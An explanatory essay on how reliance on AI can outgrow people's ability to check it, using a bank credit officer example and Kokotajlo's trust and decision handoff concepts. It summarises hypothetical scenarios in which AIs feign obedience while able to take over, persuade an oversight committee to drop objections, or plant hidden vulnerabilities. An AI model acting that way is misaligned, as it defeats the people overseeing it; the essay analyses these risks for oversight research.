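# The handoff of trust: when reliance on AI outruns the human ability to evaluate, contest or correct it

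## Reliance, trust and responsibility: the basic ideas

A handoff of trust happens when people's reliance on an AI system outgrows their ability to evaluate, contest and correct its work, but they are still responsible for the results. The phrase also has a narrower use in AI safety. In March 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used it for trusting an AI not to seriously harm you when it could if it chose to. Both uses depend on older ideas about people and machines, which an ordinary office job can illustrate.

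Imagine a credit officer at a bank where an AI system scores each loan application and recommends approving or declining it. The officer reads the file and the recommendation, then signs. At first she handles 20 applications a day, spending about 24 minutes on each. The recommendations turn out well, so the bank sends her more every month, until she is signing 120 a day at four minutes each. When a borrower defaults, her manager asks her to explain, because her signature is on the loan.

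The officer *relies* on the system because she acts on its output, so the result depends on that output being right. A bank that let the system grant loans with nobody signing would also be relying on it. She may or may not *trust* it. Trust is the attitude of someone who expects the system to do well and is vulnerable if it does not. Her review is a form of *human oversight*, in which a person watches or reviews an AI's work and has the power to reject it, correct it or stop it. She bears *responsibility* because she must account for a bad loan and take the consequences.

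Current practice relies heavily on human oversight. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 research papers, describes oversight as an important strategy for limiting the harm that generative AI can do. But it also notes that people who rely too heavily on a system have trouble finding and correcting its mistakes. The officer's power to reject a recommendation is useful only if she can tell when the recommendation is wrong.

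### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and predate current AI by decades. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or makes bad decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped.

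They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which designers tend to cause by ignoring how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose one loan application in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a fraud alarm catches almost every fraud but also goes off for 5% of honest applications. In 1,000 applications, the loan officer will see about 50 false alarms and one real one. She will probably learn to dismiss the alarms without checking them, including the real one.

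Parasuraman and Riley had a further category, *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation. The credit officer, for example, has four minutes per loan because of the volume the bank set, not because anyone there worked out that four minutes was enough. Some of what looks like carelessness in a reviewer therefore results from decisions made by whoever designed the job.

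Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude that guides how far people rely on a machine. They argued that trust should match what the machine can do, and called this match *calibration*. They called trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also described operators in some paper mills who made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

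Besides being calibrated on average, trust needs what Lee and See called resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If the accuracy of the loan scores drops sharply and the officer's confidence barely changes, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system. The scores might be excellent for salaried applicants and poor for the self-employed. An officer with the same middling trust in every score would then trust the first group's scores too little and the second's too much, even if her level of trust was right for the applicants as a whole.

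Lee and See also explained why people need trust. It replaces supervision when nobody can observe directly, and it guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which Lee and See identified as the most widely used, likewise describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". At the bank, each time the number of applications rises, the officer checks a little less and has to trust the system a little more, without learning whether it deserves that trust.

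She may also trust it for different things. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). Wood's main example is military. A targeting system might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of civilians nearby, and a single rating of its "trustworthiness" would hide that crucial failure. People mostly ask about performance when they judge machines, but a bank has reason to ask about more, since a score can predict defaults well and still be unfair to some applicants.

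### Relying without trusting

Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it or not, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. People therefore sometimes don't use tools they trust. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

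People also use tools they distrust, for much the same reasons. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives that lead people to rely on AI whatever they think of it. The credit officer might think the scores are mediocre and follow them anyway, because rejecting one means writing a justification and she has 119 other files to review.

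Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found both trust without reliance and reliance without trust in the same people. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students who were comparing human-written and AI-written explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students respected their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI was unreliable but used it constantly because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," said one student, who also called it terrible at maths. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they make the mechanism plausible. If people use AI for convenience, making it more accurate or having it disclose more of its errors may do little to change how much they use it.

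*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found a similar pattern. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% of people used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The survey also found that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. The fieldwork ended in early 2025, so the figures describe people's habits with older systems.

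Trust still matters to whether people follow an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the advice. The correlation was 0.425, which means trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation (0.425 squared). One participant's comment suggests that trust affects whether people check an AI's claims: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." This person had evidence to check. Distrust would have been less help to someone without evidence or the time to read it.

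### Appropriate reliance

Neither trust nor reliance is good or bad in itself. An organisation wants *appropriate reliance* from its reviewers, which means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. The table shows how this might look for 200 of the credit officer's applications, in an invented month when she still has 24 minutes for each.

| | She follows the recommendation | She rejects it |
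|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right (184) | 179 | 5 |
| The recommendation is wrong (16) | 6 | 10 |

She makes the right decision in 189 cases, against 184 for the system alone, so her review adds five right decisions. If her time is cut to four minutes and she signs whatever the system recommends, the share of right decisions falls from 94.5% to 92%. Her manager would hardly notice the drop, but she used to stop 10 of the 16 wrong recommendations and now she stops none. When a system is usually right, the loss of its human check can go unnoticed because the check only mattered in a small number of cases.

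This is why researchers have become wary of trust scores and rates of agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argued that measuring people's trust does not show whether they rely on AI appropriately. They point out that users of a very accurate system can perform well by accepting all its advice, but that this is compliance rather than appropriate reliance. They favour a definition that requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, the officer who signs everything fails even in a month when the system makes no mistakes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent generative AI use, likewise concludes that a trust score cannot establish good judgement. It matters more whether someone's trust changes with evidence of how the system performs,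 and whether their actions fit the risk of the task.

Judging reliance case by case is open to a reasonable objection. Passi and colleagues take it from Fok and Weld, who imagine a person who is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person who follows the AI surely acts sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore grade the strategy, counting reliance as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. This seems right as a judgement of the person, but somebody has to know how accurate the AI is on cases of this kind, which means checking the system's record rather than the single output.

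For loans, that record is hard to compile. A bad approval may take years to discover, and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to prove the refusal wrong. Passi and colleagues note that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance assume that the right answer is known and that an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Generative AI often breaks both assumptions. A summary, for example, can be mostly accurate but still contain errors. Participants in the experiments also differ from the credit officer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with expertise in the field or in AI.

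Appropriate reliance can also fail when people agree with an AI's conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which such agreement reduced people's scrutiny of the AI's reasoning. An officer already inclined to approve a loan has little reason to ask how the system reached the same conclusion. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without looking for or weighing contrary evidence.

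Responsibility, meanwhile, stays with the person using the system. Wood argues that people who use opaque AI in medicine or war should see themselves as handlers, like those of working dogs, with clear and traceable responsibility for what happens. Wood also expects them to have the understanding and judgement to use such systems well. The credit officer began with both the responsibility and the means to exercise it. At 120 applications a day, her signature still makes her responsible, but by then she may be close to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little power to control.

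### How widely people rely on AI at work

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier the figure was 10%, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025). In finance, the credit officer's industry, it had reached 29%. These surveys measure use, which is broader than reliance. An employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym counts as a user, but a bad answer would do them little harm.

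Among software developers who use AI coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Stack Overflow also asked roughly 14,300 people how much they trusted AI output in their work. By far the most common answer, at 48%, was that they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks.

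That is a sensible policy, and the credit officer could have given the same answer when she had 24 minutes for each file. With four minutes, she can no longer meet her own condition, but she still signs, and the bank still holds her responsible for what she signs. When reliance grows and the ability to check does not, what changes for the decisions and the people who answer for them?

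## Handing over trust and handing over decisions

By the time the credit officer is signing 120 files a day, the AI system may in practice be deciding who gets a loan. Her bank may also have lost its protection against a system that worked against it, because she would no longer notice. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a short draft posted on 16 March for feedback, treats these as separate kinds of handoff. He wanted decision-makers to keep track of both. He also expected handoff to become a heated political topic, with critics of any plan for advanced AI asking where the plan involved handoff.

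### Two kinds of handoff

In a *trust handoff*, an AI or a group of AIs could seriously harm you if it chose to, and you are counting on it not to. In a *decision handoff*, you let AIs make decisions on their own, either officially or in practice. It is still a decision handoff if a human has to approve each decision but approves nearly everything the AI suggests.

Kokotajlo gave a small and a large example of each kind of handoff. In his small example of handing over trust, a programmer has used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write most of a project. Anthropic's security tests indicate that the model could have planted vulnerabilities without the programmer noticing. The programmer thinks it probably didn't, and carries on.

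*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others about the arrival of superhuman AI, gives a large-scale example. By September 2027 in the scenario, a company called OpenBrain is running many thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4. Agent-4 is better than any human at coding and hacking, has done much of the work on its own network's security, and regularly advises the company's leaders on strategy. OpenBrain now has it designing its successor, Agent-5, and making sure that Agent-5 has the right goals. Agent-4 seems loyal, but if it isn't, it and its successors could plausibly end up controlling the world.

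In the small handoff of decisions, the programmer stops choosing details such as file structures. He gives the AI a general goal and presses a key to accept each suggestion, unless he can tell within two seconds that it is absurd. The large handoff happens in July 2028 of the same scenario. The United States has a superintelligent system, Safer-4, whose rules require it to obey a human Oversight Committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree that they had only wasted time.

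The committee has a sensible reason to keep quiet, since its objections have a poor record. But most of its evidence for that record comes from Safer-4's own explanations. A very persuasive system with bad goals could have produced the same run of withdrawn objections.

One commenter found the distinction useless for most of the post. Kokotajlo replied that it would help him in arguments. When he objects that someone's plan hands everything to AIs as soon as possible, he expects to hear that the AIs will stay in the data centre and humans will make all the important decisions. That may be true, but it rules out only a decision handoff. OpenBrain's executives are still giving the orders in September 2027, when Agent-4 can already take over.

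### The child king and his vizier

A decision handoff can happen without the AI overruling anyone. Kokotajlo compares it to a child king trusting a grand vizier to run his kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

Niu (2026) draws a similar lesson from imperial China. In what Niu calls "chancellorization", formal authority stays where it was while the actual capacity to govern moves to an intermediary. Niu adds that AI-mediated decision support can make failures less likely to become public and open to challenge, even if the underlying risk is no lower. A king in that position would hear less about what was going wrong and so have less reason to take back control. Niu argues from history and theory and does not establish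 how often this shift happens in organisations that use AI.

Kokotajlo's prediction test can mislead when a person and an AI system usually agree. In the careful month described earlier, the credit officer followed 185 of the system's 200 recommendations. An outsider who predicted that she would always follow the system would have been right 92.5% of the time, even though her review was still catching most of the system's mistakes. Once she signs everything, the same prediction is right 100% of the time. The figures are close because she would have agreed with the system about most applicants on her own. To find out who is deciding, the outsider has to look at the cases where she would have chosen differently.

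### One handoff without the other

Kokotajlo thinks a decision handoff strongly suggests a trust handoff but does not guarantee one. AIs might make every important decision while other AIs and human monitors guarded them so well that any attempt to take over would fail. He finds this hard to imagine. One difficulty is that the important decisions would include some about the guards, such as what they may inspect and when to replace them. The AIs would control their own supervision if they made those decisions, and would not be making every important decision if humans made them instead.

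Smaller decisions are easy to hand over without risking serious harm. Suppose the bank lets its system grant loans of up to $2,000 without a signature, caps it at 120 loans a day and audits them every evening. The bank can lose at most $240,000 before someone steps in, so it is safe from serious harm if it can absorb that loss. If it raises the limit to $200,000 a loan and audits once a month, the system could ruin it. Kokotajlo's own example from medicine resembles the second arrangement. A hospital might let an AI make many decisions about patients' care because it is more competent than the doctors and nurses, but the AI could then easily kill those patients if it decided to.

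The words "if it chose to" matter here because an ordinary credit-scoring model has no aims of its own, so far as anyone can tell. The bank has to worry about the model's mistakes, or about someone tampering with it, but not about betrayal. Kokotajlo's *exposure sense* of trust handoff therefore fits such a model poorly. The broader *checking sense*, in which reliance has outgrown people's ability to check, fits it well, because the officer can miss an error, intended or not.

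People can also hand over trust before they hand over decisions, and Kokotajlo thinks they usually will. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where AIs take over, humanity passes the point of no return around September 2027, but the AIs choose to appear obedient. For at least several months, chief executives and politicians keep arguing about what to do and giving orders, and the AIs carry them out. In the other ending, the AIs turn out to be loyal, and the gap between the two handoffs is longer. During either gap, people would see the usual signs of human control.

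The two handoffs also call for different kinds of confidence. Kokotajlo imagines the board of a fast-growing nonprofit choosing a chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board, scheme to remove their rivals from it, or make themselves impossible to fire. Another would never do any of that and would always follow orders, but has different values and is more willing to take risks. The board could safely give this candidate power and still regret letting them set the organisation's direction. An honest, obedient AI might likewise be safe to have around but a bad choice to put in charge. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Stastny, uses "defer" to mean something close to a complete decision handoff on safety at an AI company.

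### Degrees of handoff

Both handoffs come in degrees, and Kokotajlo treats them as all-or-nothing only for convenience. A trust handoff varies with how easily the AIs could do harm and with which AIs would have to take part. At one extreme, a single agent runs the security system and could replace the whole network with copies of itself. At the other, many models from different companies monitor one another, and things go wrong only if they all collude. A decision handoff varies with how much latitude the AIs have. A combat drone may act with no human involved. Other AIs may need approval from people who have strong opinions and put real effort into each decision, and with enough of that effort the arrangement is no longer a handoff.

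*Handoff* (2026), an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, distinguishes seven dimensions of handoff, including trust and decision-making. Its standard example is an AI company that hands over to its own AIs. The table uses invented details to compare that company with the credit officer's bank.

| Dimension | What varies | The bank | The AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
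| Trust | How badly the AIs could harm people if they wanted to | Loan losses | Loss of the company, or far worse |
| Decision-making | How much scrutiny humans still apply | Four minutes a file | A weekly summary for the board |
| Scale | Who has handed over, from one person to all of humanity | One lending department | A whole company |
| Scope | Which decisions the AIs make | Approving or declining loans | Research, new models, dealings with governments and customers |
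| Capability | How able the AIs are at the time | Good at predicting defaults | Able to do most of the staff's work |
| Reversibility | How easily humans could take the decisions back | Easily, while officers can still assess a loan | With difficulty, if the AIs have rebuilt the company's systems |
| Transparency | Who knows about the handoff | Perhaps only the officer | Perhaps only senior staff |

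These dimensions can vary independently. The bank's handoff is narrow and fairly easy to reverse, but it is hidden from the people who would need to reverse it. Its managers see a signature on every loan and may believe that a person is deciding. If an AI company publicly announced that its models would set its research priorities, it would be handing over much more, but outsiders could at least object.

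More capable AIs make better decisions, but they are not always safer, because they are harder to oversee and have more ways to do harm. Reversing a handoff requires people who can still do the work, as well as the legal power to switch the system off. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) considers the possibility that AIs might hand decisions back themselves, and recommends keeping human institutions in place in case they do.

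### Objections to the distinction

The most detailed criticism came in a comment on the post from Onni, who writes the blog *Words of What Could Be*. Onni complained that nothing marks where a handoff begins. Kokotajlo had suggested that humanity might ideally avoid a trust handoff forever by having AIs watch one another, but he had also described such a world as one extreme of trust handoff.

Onni thought this would encourage a motte-and-bailey, in which someone argues for a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, then returns to the bold one. The modest claim here, which hardly anyone would dispute, is that AIs running the whole economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated. It doesn't support the bold claim that humanity will inevitably make a very risky handoff. Onni added that without a line between handoff and no handoff, nobody could show that a prediction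 about the date of a trust handoff was wrong.

Kokotajlo asked for more detail about the motte-and-bailey and denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable, though he agreed that they would ideally be easier to measure. His defence is reasonable if people specify which AIs they mean, what harm, and how likely an attempt would be to succeed. For example, someone might predict that by next June, testers acting as a hostile coding model will be able to plant a serious flaw in a company's software and get it past the reviewers in half of their attempts. The company could run that test and might find that the prediction was false.

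Another exchange in the comments shows why those details matter. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, probably couldn't carry out significant subtle sabotage without it often becoming obvious. This seems to conflict with Kokotajlo's example of a programmer whose AI could have planted vulnerabilities unnoticed. But a model might hide one flaw from one inattentive programmer and still fail to sabotage a company that was watching for sabotage. The programmer would then have made a trust handoff and the company would not have, even though both used the same model.

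Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust. Other people working on these scenarios largely agree. According to the roadmap summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), AI companies will probably hand over control without deciding to, by building more capable systems until humans are too slow to follow events and the AIs are in charge in practice. *AI 2027* gives an everyday example, in which most people at first refuse to let AI agents buy things without asking, then gradually accept it for small purchases as the agents prove reliable.

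The credit officer's bank changed in the same way, since nobody there chose a day for her review to stop working. The concept is still worth keeping, but the lack of a clear moment is a reason to choose thresholds in advance and check whether the organisation has crossed them, as the roadmap also recommends.

Onni's comparison with human society is harder to answer. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them. The working class could probably seize the shareholders' property if it acted together. Yet it would be odd to say shareholders have "handed off trust" to the workers, because society gives people strong incentives not to destroy the companies they work for. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terminology.

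The comparison with employees is strongest as an objection to the idea of a trust handoff to all AIs collectively. Employees have different interests, they would struggle to organise in secret, and any one of them might warn the owners. Competing AIs from different companies might be divided in similar ways. Thousands of copies of Agent-4 have much less to divide them, because if one copy has a reason to betray OpenBrain, the others may well have it too.

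Onni was right that the word "trust" can mislead. Kokotajlo had written that, to a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. Another commenter replied that it might be wise to hand over trust even when there was a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo said that he had allowed for this and that they didn't disagree much. People in that position would see betrayal as a real possibility and go ahead anyway, so they would make a trust handoff while feeling very little trust. They would certainly be exposed to betrayal, whatever their attitude towards the AI.

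When Kokotajlo asked for better terms, Onni suggested looking at the opposite quantity: how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks and balances are, and whether one AI holds power or many competing ones do. These questions are more practical, and an organisation can start answering them today. They also resemble how people think about human power, as when a board is tempted not to interfere with a brilliant chief executive.

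However, people's exposure depends on what the AI could do as well as on what its overseers could stop. Another commenter equated trust handoff with "giving up on control", and Kokotajlo answered that a company could give up on controlling its AIs while they were still too weak to take over. The company would then have almost no oversight but little exposure. If a much more capable model arrived and the oversight stayed the same, the company would be in danger.

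The distinction therefore works as a description of two situations that people often confuse, but it is a poor label for a single event in history unless whoever uses it supplies the missing details. Usage is also unsettled. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adopts both terms but assumes that both handoffs have happened. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the next scenario from Kokotajlo's team, a co-author simply wrote of "handoff to the AIs".

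### Epistemic handoff

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed a third kind, *epistemic handoff* ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). An example would be a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on briefings and analyses from Agent-4. The commenter thought this was close to a disguised decision handoff.

This can happen in a loan office too. Suppose the bank's AI stops making recommendations and only summarises each file. The loan officer's rule is to decline anyone with two or more serious warning signs. One applicant has three: missed payments, a recent job loss and a large undisclosed debt. The summary mentions only the missed payments, so she approves the loan. She has applied her own rule correctly, but the AI has still determined the result. Her *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations that she rejects or changes, would not reveal this, because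 there was no recommendation to reject.

Leaders have always depended on what other people tell them, so relying on briefings does not by itself mean giving up a decision. A president with several human advisers can compare their accounts and ask one why another disagrees. If Agent-4 writes every briefing, the president has nothing to compare them with. Even then, two presidents with identical briefings might act differently, because one is more willing to risk soldiers' lives to rescue hostages. The president can still make that choice as long as the briefings present the rescue as a real option, but an AI that describes only one option as feasible has come close to making the decision.

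Military writers have a similar worry about private suppliers. Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the term "epistemic delegation" for the growing role of commercial platforms in collecting, ranking and displaying the information behind military action. A commander may keep full authority over a strike while someone else's software determines which data to include, which threats look urgent and which options look efficient. In that case, a company may control what the commander knows as much as an AI does.

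Intelligence agencies are moving some of this work to AI. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic platforms within a couple of years, Lawfare reported. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. Human analysts could still reject a draft. But if the same model wrote a judgement and checked it, a blind spot could affect both steps.

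*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Generative models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, and analysts can spread them by sharing their work. A president might then hear the same conclusion from three analysts and take it as strong confirmation, even though all three got it from the same model. The article describes this risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

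Another Lawfare article, which describes an AI built for the president as inevitable, gives a milder example. In it, John F. Kennedy consults a superintelligent agent during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his human advisers. The agent would have been one more source for Kennedy to compare with the others. He would have come closer to an epistemic handoff if his advisers had used the same agent to prepare.

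### An earlier meaning of handoff

Before Kokotajlo, scholars of technology and ethics used "handoff" for a different purpose. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020), Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum examined what happens when one type of component replaces another in a system of people and machines, as when AI takes over a human task. They argued that the replacement can change which values the system serves and who holds power in it, even when its function stays the same.

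Driverless cars are one example. A passenger gets to the same address whether a human or a computer drives, but Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) argued in *Through the Handoff Lens* that different designs would affect the passenger's privacy, autonomy and responsibility differently. They compared fully driverless cars, cars that assist a driver and cars connected to a wider network. Mulligan and Nissenbaum also used phone locks as an example, where passcodes and later biometric checks changed the roles of users and developers and the threats to privacy.

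An analyst using the model examines what the system does, what its parts are, where they connect, how they act on one another, and what triggered the change. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau has to keep people's answers confidential, which its statisticians used to do by methods such as suppressing some records and swapping others. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures so that nobody can work out an individual's answers.

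The purpose was still confidentiality, but theoretical computer scientists gained a role in designing the system, and someone had to set a number called epsilon. A smaller epsilon protects people's privacy better but makes the statistics less accurate. In 2010 the Bureau had published the population of each census block, its smallest unit of geography, exactly as counted. In 2020 it altered the population figures for every area smaller than a state. Those figures help determine how governments share out resources, so choosing epsilon was a policy decision as well as a technical one.

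The new method let the Bureau publish details it had kept secret, but the openness did not bring the trust and accountability the Bureau had hoped for. Abdu and colleagues concluded that people needed a say in the choices about values, and that technical documents were of little use to communities without experts they trusted to explain them.

The same five questions reveal features of the credit officer's job that Kokotajlo's terms miss. The bank's function is still to approve and decline loans. The scoring system is a new component, and the company that supplies it is perhaps a new participant. The officer sees the system's recommendation on a screen and has to write a justification to reject it but not to accept it. The trigger was the bank's wish to process more loans. If the supplier trained the system only to predict defaults, it has also helped to decide how much fairness counts, perhaps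 without anyone at the bank discussing it.

Kokotajlo's definitions describe a relationship between people and AIs, while Mulligan and Nissenbaum's model also includes the suppliers, managers and experts around them. A bank could correctly conclude that its scoring system would never choose to harm it, yet overlook how much influence it had given the system's supplier. But Mulligan and Nissenbaum's model has no separate category for a component that might turn against everyone else in the system, which is Kokotajlo's main concern.

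In other fields, a handoff transfers responsibility as well as control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that air traffic centres hand over aircraft to one another and that doctors hand over responsibility for patients. It uses the term for control passing from a malfunctioning AI back to humans, the reverse of Kokotajlo's direction. A doctor going off shift knows which colleague will take over and become responsible for the patient. At the credit officer's bank, no colleague takes over in this way, and the scoring system cannot be held responsible for a loan. One commenter asked Kokotajlo where accountability fitted in, and whether "hand off" meant delegating or transferring completely. His definitions cover who could do harm and who decides, but not who is accountable for the result.

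## When reliance exceeds the ability to evaluate, contest and correct

The checking sense of "trust handoff" applies when people rely on an AI's output and are still accountable for the results, but cannot evaluate, contest or correct enough of the output before it does harm.

Nobody checks everything, so how much checking is enough depends on how much harm an error could do and how many errors the people responsible can tolerate. Lawyers already follow a similar rule. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that, under professional guidance, they should verify an AI tool's output in proportion to the task and the tool. They can check less if earlier tests gave them good reason to rely on the tool. But they still have to review and certify a court filing before they submit it, so they are responsible for any made-up citation, whichever tool produced it.

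Some people avoid a handoff by relying on AI only where they can check it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria whose staff used AI to speed up drafting and analysis but went to Google, statutes or government reports for facts. One legal partner refused to rely on AI for current law without a way to verify that its information was up to date. Staff worried most about tracing claims to their sources when work was going to outsiders, who might ask them to justify it.

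Writers who describe this kind of handoff mostly use other names for it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) compares unexamined AI output in research to a debt. The output gets harder to verify over time, because researchers forget which statements came from evidence and which began as an AI's suggestion. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader writes about managers who keep the authority to choose while AI ranks the options and sets the default.

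People may not realise that their reliance on AI exceeds their ability to check it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey of AI users, found that users' confidence in their own checking exceeded their performance by 32.2 percentage points. Asking reviewers whether they can keep up is therefore a poor way to measure whether they can.

### Where the idea comes from

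In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked a popular belief that people could always interfere with a machine because they had made it. He cited programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he worried that it might finish its task before anyone understood how it worked. Human criticism might then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

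He also saw that people could lose control of a machine they were able to switch off if they lacked the information to know when to do so. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but don't tell them what position their body is in, so they can't stand up any more than a paralysed patient can.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, quoted Wiener's warning 12 years later and said it had come true. Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) discussed the computer systems the US military used to select targets in Vietnam and run war games. Teams of programmers had spent years building them from a patchwork of techniques. By the time the systems came into use, most of the original programmers had left, and no small group of people could still understand how they worked.

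Weizenbaum thought that, as a result, organisations were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly and that nobody could change much, because a big change to a program that people don't understand will probably break it. He also thought that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", since no human answered any longer for the machine's output. In the checking sense, by contrast, the credit officer's manager still wants an explanation from her when a loan goes bad.

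Weizenbaum developed his criticisms in a 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He says in the preface, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. The checking sense does not depend on that view, because it applies to any task where people are accountable for work they cannot check, including tasks that nobody minds giving to a computer.

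In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), his student Ronni Rosenberg made the link with trust explicit, arguing that people who use a system they can't understand or check must not only rely on it but also trust it without justification. Whether they understand it depends on what they need to do. Clerks who use an airline's booking system every day might understand it well enough for their work, while an analyst who has to modify it might not.

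Rosenberg also responded to the economic case for not checking. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had remarked that a well-paid employee could not afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer could do in minutes. Rosenberg replied that where vital decisions are at stake, as in military command, unjustified dependence on the computer may be too great a risk. Both points still hold. Checking everything would often cancel the savings that made the AI worth using, but those savings do not make a serious mistake any less harmful.

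### Evaluating, contesting and correcting

Evaluating an output means judging whether it is right. Contesting it means challenging the reasons for it and getting a response from someone with the power to act. Correcting it means changing or stopping it before it does harm. An error can persist if any one of these abilities is missing.

In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein imagines an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable. The answer is confident and cites precedents, so the worker skims it and sends an email based on it. The worker could have asked a lawyer or waited a day, but had no reason to, because nothing looked wrong. Stein points out that someone in this position might not recognise the failure even afterwards. If the other side quietly drops the deal, the worker may never connect that with the clause.

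Other people can see an error but have no way to contest it. Bader mentions a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. Suppose she notices that it leaves out a strong candidate. She has time to add him before the interviews, but she can't find out how the system ranked the applicants, and her company makes recruiters defend every departure from the ranking, so she lets the list stand. Bader argues that, beyond a theoretical right to override a system, employees need alternatives, enough evidence to assess a recommendation, and a practical way to challenge it.

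The candidate is in a worse position because he may not know there was a ranking. *The AI bargain* (2026) argues that democracy depends on people being able to ask why a bank denied them a loan or why a school flagged a student.

People may be able to evaluate and contest an AI's output but still be too late to correct it. Suppose an airline's AI agent emails 50,000 customers a fare of $12 that should have been $120. The staff notice within a minute and nobody defends the price, but thousands of customers have already booked.

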